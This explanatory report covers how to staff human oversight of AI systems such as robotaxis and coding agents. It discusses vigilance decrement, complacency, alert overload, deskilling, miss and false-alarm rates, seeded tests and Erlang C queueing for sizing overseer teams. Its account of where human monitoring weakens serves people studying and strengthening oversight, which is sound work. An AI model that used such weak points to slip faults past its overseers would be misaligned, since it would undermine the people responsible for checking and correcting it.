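# Staffing human oversight of AI systems when the overseers' performance falls

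## What does staffing the oversight of an AI system involve?

People who oversee an AI system watch it, help it out of difficulty, check its output and, where necessary, stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They stress that it is deliberate because an organisation has to give somebody the post, train that person and fit the post into its structure. Staffing means filling such posts, and it covers how many people are on duty, what they know, what they are allowed to do and what condition they are in.

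An overseer is a person whose job is to watch, assist, review or stop an AI system. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. One company can be both. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, develops the software that drives its robotaxis and runs the taxi service. Such jobs are older than AI, and Gaube and colleagues point out that researchers have studied similar problems in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production for decades.

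### Three forms of oversight

An overseer can approve an action before the system carries it out, answer the system's requests for help, or review its work live or afterward.

Under prior approval, the system prepares an action but cannot proceed until a person agrees. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and communications regulator, recommends such checkpoints when an AI agent's actions are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task over several steps. IMDA describes the case of Dayos, a Singapore automation company that uses an agent on its internal IT requests. For about 30% of tickets, such as a failed connection between two programs, the agent searches the logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix. A qualified engineer,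 who is an overseer whatever their job title, then reviews the write-up and has to sign off before anything executes.

The more actions a deployer requires approval for, the more work reaches the overseer. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent builds and uses internally, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them. IMDA reports that this approval lasts only for the session. If Tencent also required approval for every file the agent opened, its engineers would face many more prompts, most of them trivial.

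Other overseers answer requests from a system that works alone until it runs into trouble. A remote assistant, for example, advises a driverless vehicle from a distance without driving it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants do not watch any vehicle continuously but respond to specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. Advising and driving are not entirely separate, however. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff could prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, though Waymo told Congress that this had not happened outside training.

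In this form of oversight, the assistant hears only about the difficulties that the software recognises, and hiring more assistants does not change that. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, so a deployer should not assume that a system will hand over control in unusual situations. A quiet shift at the assistance desk may therefore include problems that the software did not detect.

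The system also needs a safe state, such as parked or paused, in which it can wait for a response to its request without causing harm. For software agents, IMDA similarly suggests that the system should deny an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable.

The remaining form of oversight is review, which can happen live or afterwards. A radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient, an example from Gaube and colleagues, is reviewing live, while there is still time to prevent harm. Dayos reviews afterwards. Its agent handles a further 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer checks a cross-section of them biweekly. Dayos accepts the delay because every action in this group is reversible. Where actions are irreversible, the EDPS objection to sampling applies fully: the harm may already have happened,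 and people whose cases fall outside the sample get no review.

Reviewers often use an automated monitor, software that watches an AI system and flags cases for them. The monitor reduces how much they have to look at, but they see mostly what it flags.

One person may do all of this in an afternoon. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study in which Anthropic, an AI developer, examined how people use its coding agent. Experienced users shifted towards letting the agent proceed without approving each action, yet they interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. The agent paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The mix of tasks matters for staffing because approvals rise with the number of actions the system attempts and requests for help are unpredictable, whereas an audit can usually wait.

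### What staffing has to supply

An organisation needs enough people on duty, and they need the right skills, the authority to intervene, and mental and physical fitness for the work. Skills, authority and fitness correspond closely to the conditions that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets for an effective overseer, who needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions describe one overseer at a time, so they do not include headcount, which an organisation running a fleet must add as a further requirement.

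The usual measure of staffing is the staffing ratio, the number of overseers on duty for each system or vehicle in operation. Waymo reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43 vehicles. The 70 include a US team that deals with emergency responders and the aftermath of collisions, so the number free for routine requests is probably smaller.

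Whether 70 is enough depends on the offered load, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes to handle. The result is the average number of overseers kept busy. If a fleet sends 120 requests an hour and each takes three minutes, the offered load is six. Nobody outside the companies can calculate this for robotaxis. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven driverless-vehicle companies and none disclosed how often its assistants step in.

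An overseer's skill depends partly on knowing the subject and partly on knowing how the system fails. IMDA notes that a person who has an agent write software may lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust. A prompt to approve the code will not supply that knowledge. The EDPS wants training to include real cases in which the system was wrong. Waymo's published requirements for all its assistants (a driving licence, checks on driving and criminal records, drug tests, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition) mostly establish that a person is eligible and fit. They are less useful for judging how well the person handles a vehicle that cannot determine how to proceed at a junction.

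Skills also fade, so some professions attach conditions to keeping an authorisation. Currency means having done enough of a type of work recently to remain authorised to do it. Requalification is the training and testing an overseer must pass to keep or regain authorisation.

Overseers need the power to change outcomes, which a button on a screen does not guarantee. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it had an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The group's expertise therefore made little difference. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

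A fit state includes both physical condition and willingness to do the job. Sterz and colleagues say overseers can lose self-control over the task through severe lack of sleep, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The organisation shapes willingness at least as much as the individual does. In Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019, software compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments, and staff were responsible for reviewing the resulting debt notices. Many processed the notices without proper review. According to the EDPS, these employees had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but management set targets for volume.

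### Reduced performance in a person and in a team

Performance can fall in an individual overseer or across a team. An individual may be tired, inattentive or out of practice. One form of inattention is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting problems the longer they watch. A team may be short of people because of illness or unfilled posts, or it may have its usual number of staff but face a surge of work.

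A workload problem can appear even when every individual is capable. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops explored how to design a better interface and did not measure how many grading errors people overlooked. But a deployer that set such a pace every day would have a team-level problem, even if its staff were alert and expert.

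The two levels need different remedies. A rested overseer still cannot clear a queue that grows faster than one person can work, and adding a colleague does not restore a skill that nobody on the team has practised for a year. Problems at each level also worsen those at the other, since overseers on a short-handed team tend to work longer shifts with fewer breaks.

Oversight can be poor even when every post is filled. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Client advisors supervised the algorithm and had formal authority to override its classifications. According to the EDPS, the advisors had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.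 Hiring more advisors would have eased the workload but would not have stopped managers from discouraging or forbidding overrides.

### Misses and false alarms

To say that oversight has got worse, an organisation needs some measure of how good it was. A miss is a faulty output that the overseer lets through. A false alarm is a sound output that the overseer stops. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them faulty, and an overseer catches 7 of the faults and wrongly stops 50 sound outputs:

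| | Overseer stops it | Overseer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | 7 (caught) | 3 (misses) | 10 |
| Sound output | 50 (false alarms) | 940 (correctly passed) | 990 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that an overseer fails to notice, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer stops, here 50 out of 990, or about 5%. Because faults are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate makes most interventions mistaken. Only 7 of the 57 stopped outputs, about one in eight, were faulty.

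Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer's performance in such a case. The overseer in the table makes the right call 947 times in 1,000, while somebody who approved everything without reading it would be right 990 times but miss every fault.

Misses and false alarms also trade off against each other. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how much evidence they want before acting. An overseer who becomes more suspicious might catch 9 faults instead of 7 but wrongly stop 200 outputs instead of 50, without getting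 any better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Judging whether an overseer has improved therefore requires both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

How many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss depends on the work. On a train that brakes automatically for people on the track, a false alarm might only cause a delay, as *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) observes, while a missed person could die. (The errors in that study are the AI system's, but the asymmetry is the same for an overseer.) False alarms still take up staff time. If each stopped output takes six minutes to sort out, the 50 false alarms in the table take five hours and the 7 real faults take 42 minutes. If the 1,000 outputs arrived every hour, false alarms alone would keep five overseers busy.

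The table assumes that somebody knows there were 10 faults. In live work nobody does, so deployers tend to rely on what they can count. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, though it may also be a sign of a good system. In Spain, an external audit of Viogén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS cites as a reason to doubt how independent their judgment was. The overseer in the table lets through about 94% of outputs and catches most of the faults, but an overseer who stopped 57 outputs at random would have the same override rate and catch, on average, fewer than one fault.

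A seeded test places a known fault in real work to see whether the overseer catches it. The EDPS describes a scheme already used with baggage screeners, in which software inserts realistic but fictitious threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed them. Because the organisation knows how many faults it planted, it can calculate the miss rate for those faults and compare it from month to month. If the rate rises, the organisation might send an overseer for requalification, and a regulator might begin enhanced inspection, meaning extra checks when an organisation's performance worsens.

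## Why do overseers get worse, and by how much?

An overseer's miss rate can rise for several reasons. The overseer may have watched for too long, or seen so few faults that they no longer expect one. They may trust the system too much, have more to check than they can manage, be short of sleep, or have lost the skill to recognise a fault. An organisation has to tell these causes apart because a rest helps with only some of them. The evidence varies in quality, and much of it comes from radar, X-ray screening and other work that predates AI agents.

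### Time on watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator could usefully watch a screen. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test around a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* says the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about once every 100 steps, and observers had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell by about 10 percent within the first half-hour and did not recover while the watch continued, but observers who had the break recovered fully.

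Mackworth also tried other ways to keep people alert. He gave some observers a second display showing an aircraft and warned them to expect more signals when it entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. Others received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. A warning at the start of a shift is therefore a poor way to keep an overseer alert throughout it.

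Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review about 75 years of experiments and find support for several explanations. Observers may get worse at telling signals from noise, or they may come to want more evidence before they report anything. Some early researchers thought that the first happens when events come quickly and the second when events come slowly. A simpler possibility is that people spend parts of the watch not looking, because they are daydreaming or have nodded off. Someone who isn't looking detects no signals and raises no false alarms, and in the data this is hard to distinguish from poorer discrimination combined with reluctance to report. The cause matters because a clearer display might help an overseer who struggles to see the fault but not one who has looked away.

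Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, used a task closer to real work than watching a pointer. They asked 42 full-time CCTV operators to watch a 90-minute video and spot four types of target behaviour. The group as a whole showed no decline in vigilance. The researchers then added 31 novices and divided the professionals into generalists and specialists, based on the surveillance they did at work. Novices and generalists got worse over the session, while specialists held steady for an hour and then improved.

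Participants in the CCTV study caught only about half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Donald (2011) notes in *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, the thesis behind the study, that every target behaviour was visible on the screen. For an organisation that relies on such operators, these misses are a bigger problem than the decline during the session. Shorter watches would not have helped the specialists, who did best in the last half-hour. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, a paper on the same 73 participants, describes each person drifting in and out of engagement in a different pattern, so a break at a fixed time would come too late for some and interrupt others at their best.

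The strongest evidence against the half-hour limit comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they caught did not change over 200 mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th mammogram, because they recalled fewer healthy women. They also sped up, from about 74 seconds a case to about 55.

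The experts chose their own breaks, so this was not an experiment on rest, and differences between the women seen early and late in a session could in principle explain the pattern. The researchers could check this because, in one arm of the trial that supplied their data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders. The recall rate fell with time for both. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, is less reassuring because the number of cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%.

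Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in the Medline database, but only four earlier studies of it in real work, with conflicting results. Laboratory participants know that missing a signal will harm nobody. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* adds that many laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding, so it is doubtful that the results carry over to an office.

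These objections rule out 30 minutes as a general limit, but not the vigilance decrement itself. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it, whereas Mackworth's observers watched a pointer that kept moving. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners, who also controlled their own pace, found little decline at low and medium workloads but a clear one when bags arrived quickly. An overseer who works through a queue of finished outputs is probably like the radiologist, while one who watches live video from a vehicle, or an agent's actions as they scroll past, is closer to Mackworth's observers. This comparison is an inference, since none of these studies involved people overseeing an AI agent.

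### Rare faults

People who rarely find a target become more willing to conclude that there isn't one. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the late 1960s in which observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The experimenters varied how often this happened, from 2% to 36% of rows. When targets were more common, observers caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms.

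Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use a model of visual search to explain why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the model, searchers decide whether a suspicious spot is a target and when to stop looking. When targets are rare, searchers want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless spot stays the same. If the model is right, teaching overseers more about what faults look like will not do much to reduce the misses caused by rarity.

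As an AI system improves, its faults become rarer and its overseer is likely to get worse at finding them. Suppose a system produces 100 faulty outputs in every 1,000 and the overseer misses 10% of them, so 10 get through. The developer then improves the system until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are faulty, and the overseer's miss rate rises to 30%. Only 3 faults now get through, so the public is better off. But the overseer catches 7 faults instead of 90 in the same hours of work, and a deployer that still quotes the old miss rate understates the current one by a factor of three.

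The rarity of real faults also complicates seeded tests, because planting faults makes faults more common. If a deployer plants many, its overseers may search harder than they otherwise would, and the test will then overstate their usual performance.

The size of the effect in AI oversight is unknown. Breast screening shows how experts can perform when about 1% of cases are positive, even with two of them examining every woman's mammograms. In the English data, screening found 8,761 cancers and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years, so screening found about 81% of the known cases. Some of the others may not have been visible at the time of screening. The data include no comparison group in which cancer was common, so they cannot show how much of the shortfall is due to rarity.

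### Trust in a system that is usually right

Complacency can look like the vigilance decrement, but an overseer can become complacent without being bored or tired. Complacent overseers have learned that checking rarely finds a problem, and they have other things to do. The standard reference on this research, all of which predates AI agents, is a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. According to the summary in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), reliable automation makes people complacent when they are handling several tasks. The effect grows with workload and is stronger when the automation's reliability stays constant than when it varies.

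Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant had to check it, repair it if necessary and hand it over. The code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the checks supplied with the task in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

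Of 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, noticed but failed to repair four, and missed the other 39 (55%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

In all but six cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but the extra work was often the wrong kind. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and refunds, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily expose the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In 23 cases participants went no further than generic checks, and in five they produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

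A single success may have been enough to make people less vigilant. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable, though research on complacency would predict a drop.

The 55% is not a reliable estimate for working overseers. Participants had little at stake, as one remarked afterwards, and the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. If people miss rare defects more often in code review, as they do rare targets in visual search, they would do worse with an agent that seldom errs.

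Changing what the overseer sees does not obviously solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. On one task, working out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. The last study used a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

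Both studies measured how well people oversee an agent over a short session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they get worse over months, using records from public software projects in which AI agents propose code changes and people review them. The study followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved 30.1% of the agents' proposals in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

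Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also deserve more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents' developers updated them during the period. If the agents had simply improved, approval should have risen with the date, but it hardly did; it rose with the number of reviews a person had done. Experienced reviewers may, however, have learned where an agent tends to go wrong and stopped commenting on the rest. The researchers measured a change in behaviour but had no measure of code quality, so a rise in the miss rate is conjecture.

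An overseer's catch rate can also be low because others have already found the errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human working with a team of AI agents on three experiments caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that some of the agents had introduced. The agents also checked one another, and the human didn't need to catch errors they had already found, so the remaining errors can't all be counted as human misses. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human helped by noticing results that made no physical sense.

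### Overload and lost sleep

Overseers also stop checking when there is too much to check. Conklin and colleagues cite the security company Vectra AI, which reports that a team monitoring an organisation's computer networks receives an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and regards 83% as false. In studies of hospital equipment, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid. Staff learn to ignore the alerts that are nearly always harmless, which is sensible given what they have seen but slows their response to a real one. A deployer that adds an automated monitor to help its overseers can therefore worsen their performance if the monitor flags too much.

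Requests for approval from AI agents seem to have a similar effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, usually to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. The reports show that an approval step can be in place without anyone reviewing the requests, but because they cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often a prompt led somebody to stop a harmful action.

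In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. These are self-reports, and people are not always good judges of their own attention. Anthropic's study of its coding agent's users also suggested that more automatic approval does not always mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it asks to take.

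Fatigue from night work or long hours is a separate problem from a long spell at the screen. A half-hour break restored Mackworth's observers, but it cannot replace a night's sleep. The mammography results do not show that long shifts are safe, because Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted cases since the last break and did not study time of day or hours awake. Lack of sleep harms attention, but neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied sleep or shift length, so their studies cannot show how much it raises the miss rate of a person overseeing an AI agent. A deployer that runs its oversight desk through the night would do better to compare its own seeded-test results by hour of shift than to rely on a percentage from daytime experiments.

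Conklin and colleagues propose estimating how overloaded overseers are from their surroundings. On a submarine, for example, depth, nearby traffic and the rate of manoeuvres might indicate how much attention the crew has left for security alerts. They say the link between such readings and worse review is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Loss of skill

Overseers can lose the ability to recognise a fault because the system now does the work they used to practise on. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on her argument and concludes that overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer.

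Only some of the evidence cited for a decline in overseers' performance concerns people overseeing agents. Researchers have measured people approving an agent's work too readily and relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The claim that months of overseeing agents erode a person's skill rests largely on evidence from older automation and other uses of AI. One cited study, for instance, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that an experienced engineer gets worse at finding faults.

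The evidence that skill matters is better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the pattern resembles the gap between specialists and generalists in the CCTV study. If overseers did lose their programming skill, they would probably miss more defects.

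Neither result shows deskilling, because both compare different people at one time. To measure deskilling, a researcher would have to test the same people, without the system's help, before and after a period of working with it. Even then, if the study only followed a workplace as it adopted AI, a heavier workload or a change in the cases could also explain a decline. The evidence on people who work with AI agents is mostly testimony. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

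Because this evidence is missing, the size and speed of the loss are uncertain. The mechanism is much less doubtful, since few people would expect to keep a difficult skill for years without using it. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the case of newcomers, who may never acquire the skill if an agent does the work from their first day. An organisation that recruits its overseers from experienced staff could miss this for a long time, because its present overseers would keep passing their tests with skills they learned before it started using agents, while fewer and fewer people became qualified to replace them.

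## How many overseers are enough?

An organisation can work out how many overseers it needs on duty if it knows how often its AI system will need help and how long each case takes. If the system sends 60 requests an hour and each takes an overseer five minutes, the offered load is five, which means that five overseers are busy on average.

Five people on duty would not be enough. Requests arrive in clumps, and overseers cannot use the gaps between clumps to answer requests that have not arrived yet. Work piles up during the next clump, and a team with no spare capacity never clears the backlog. How many more people the organisation needs depends on how long a request can safely wait.

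### Working out the wait

The usual tool is the Erlang C formula, which dates from 1917 and which call centres use to decide how many people should answer the phones. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied it to people who help automated vehicles from a distance. It gives the probability C that a request finds every overseer busy and has to wait. With m overseers and an offered load of a:

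C = T / (S + T)

T = (aᵐ / m!) × m / (m − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The average wait is C times the average handling time, divided by m − a, the number of overseers to spare.

With seven overseers and a load of five, T is about 54.3 and S about 113.1, so C is 0.32 and about a third of requests have to wait. The average wait is 0.32 × 5 / 2, or 0.8 minutes, including requests that an overseer answers at once. Requests that have to wait do so for 2.5 minutes on average.

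| Requests per hour | Minutes each | Offered load | Overseers | Share that wait | Average wait | Share that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 32% | 0.8 min | 15% |
| 60 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 59% | 2.9 min | 39% |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 61% | 3.7 min | 44% |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 36% | 1.1 min | 18% |
| 90 | 5 | 7.5 | 7 | all, in time | grows without limit | all, in time |

Suppose the seven overseers get tired and take six minutes over each request instead of five. That is only 20% longer, but the average wait rises from 0.8 minutes to 3.7, because the load rises to six and leaves one person to spare instead of two. An eighth overseer brings the wait back down to 1.1 minutes. If the team isn't tired but one person is off sick, the wait rises nearly as much, as the row with six overseers shows.

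If 90 requests arrive every hour, seven overseers who can handle 84 between them can never catch up. The queue grows by six requests an hour, so after eight hours it is 48 long and a new request waits more than half an hour. The only real remedies are more overseers, fewer requests or quicker handling, though asking the overseers to try harder might help a little.

The six-minute figure is an assumption, since none of the fatigue research measured how much a tired overseer of an AI system slows down. Some may speed up, as mammogram readers did in a study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. If overseers rush and miss more problems, waiting times can still fall, so an organisation that tracks only waiting times could think oversight has improved. A quick answer can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven driverless-vehicle companies,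 cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### The formula's assumptions

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, at an average rate that holds steady long enough for the queue to settle. It assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that any free overseer can take any request, and that each request stays in the queue until an overseer takes it.

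Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. If every request took exactly five minutes, for instance, the formula would overestimate waits, which would be roughly half as long as in the table. But the formula underestimates waits when only certain overseers can take certain requests. Two separate teams of seven, each with a load of five, have an average wait of 49 seconds. If the same 14 people shared all the requests, the average wait would fall to 13 seconds, because nobody would sit idle while a request waited. An organisation that reserves its hardest cases for a small group of specialists has to calculate that group's load separately.

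Large pools are more efficient for the same reason, but they run with less slack, so their performance depends more on the load staying close to what planners expected. Seven overseers with a load of five can absorb a rise of up to 40% in requests before the queue grows without limit. With a load of 100, an organisation needs only about 110 overseers to keep the average wait to around seven seconds, but a 10% rise in requests is then enough to make the queue grow without limit.

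Erlang C's most important assumption is that requests for help arrive independently. If one car can't get through some roadworks, that has almost no bearing on whether a car across town will need help in the same minute. But a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, and the formula doesn't account for that.

### How long can a request wait?

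The formula gives the wait for any number of overseers, but someone has to decide what wait is acceptable. Call centres often aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Goodall thought this too lax for a vehicle that might need help in an emergency. He proposed that the chance of a vehicle needing help when no remote operator is free should be no greater than the chance of a human driver becoming incapacitated. For the driver, he used the rate among airline pilots, roughly one event in 4.3 million hours.

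A vehicle that needs help once every 397 hours meets this standard if no more than about 1 request in 11,000 arrives when every overseer is busy. A desk with a load of five would need 16 overseers instead of seven to achieve this. A very large pool needs a much smaller proportional increase in staff for the same protection. In Goodall's model, which covers every vehicle in the United States, tightening the permitted failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion required only 6.3% more operators.

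Such a strict standard makes sense if waiting for help is about as dangerous as having an unconscious driver. Many systems, though, have a safe state in which they can wait. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that if no assistant answers, an Aurora driverless truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A single robotaxi that stops at a junction is probably not in much danger either, but fifty stopped at fifty junctions can block an ambulance. A company therefore has to consider its whole fleet when it chooses a target wait.

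Work that can wait until tomorrow is much easier to staff. A reviewer who audits a sample of last week's cases needs only enough hours to cover the average load plus a margin, because work left over from a busy day can be done on a quieter one. The queueing calculation matters for live requests and approvals, where a vehicle, a customer or an AI agent has stopped until somebody responds.

### From posts to people

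Keeping seven overseers on duty day and night means filling seven posts for all 168 hours of the week. If each overseer is available for about 32 of those hours, after holidays, illness, training and breaks, one post takes 168 / 32, or 5.25 people. Seven posts take 37 people and eight take 42, so the extra overseer who made up for the team's tiredness in the example costs five salaries.

Goodall's figures imply a lower number, four people per post. He assumed that each person would work 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off, which averages 42 hours a week, and he made no allowance for leave. An anonymous reviewer of his paper pointed out that people might need shorter shifts and more breaks because the job requires vigilance.

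Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four shifts a week, for an average of 42 hours. They leave their workstations entirely during breaks. If breaks take up an hour and a half of each shift and each person is away for six weeks a year (both figures are guesses), each assistant is at the desk for an average of about 32.5 hours a week. Aurora also gives its assistants time off for fatigue, which is sensible but means somebody else must cover the desk.

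The number of overseers can vary by shift. Goodall staffed each shift for its busiest hour, with 25.3 million vehicles on American roads at the daytime peak and 17.7 million at the night-time peak. An organisation that staffed for the daily average would have more overseers than it needed at three in the morning and too few at rush hour.

### Studies of staffing ratios

Published estimates of the right staffing ratio differ by a factor of six. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) analyzes a bill that would require at least one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. The analysis found studies recommending ratios from 1:2 to 1:12, with no agreement on the best one.

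Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, point out that most earlier studies had people both watch vehicles and help them, so the number of overseers needed depended on how complicated the help was and how long it took. They separated the two jobs by having 24 participants watch simulated vehicles drive around a model of Coventry, a mid-sized English city, and decide which ones needed help. In theory, a separate operator would then take over.

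Participants did best with five to seven vehicles. With three, they tended to micromanage, calling for help that the vehicle didn't need. According to the paper's abstract, they could manage nine for a short time with no significant loss of performance, but according to Coventry University's press release about the study, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), performance dropped considerably. Perhaps the drop was too small or too uneven to reach statistical significance among 24 people. Either way, nine vehicles per person is a poor basis for a staffing plan.

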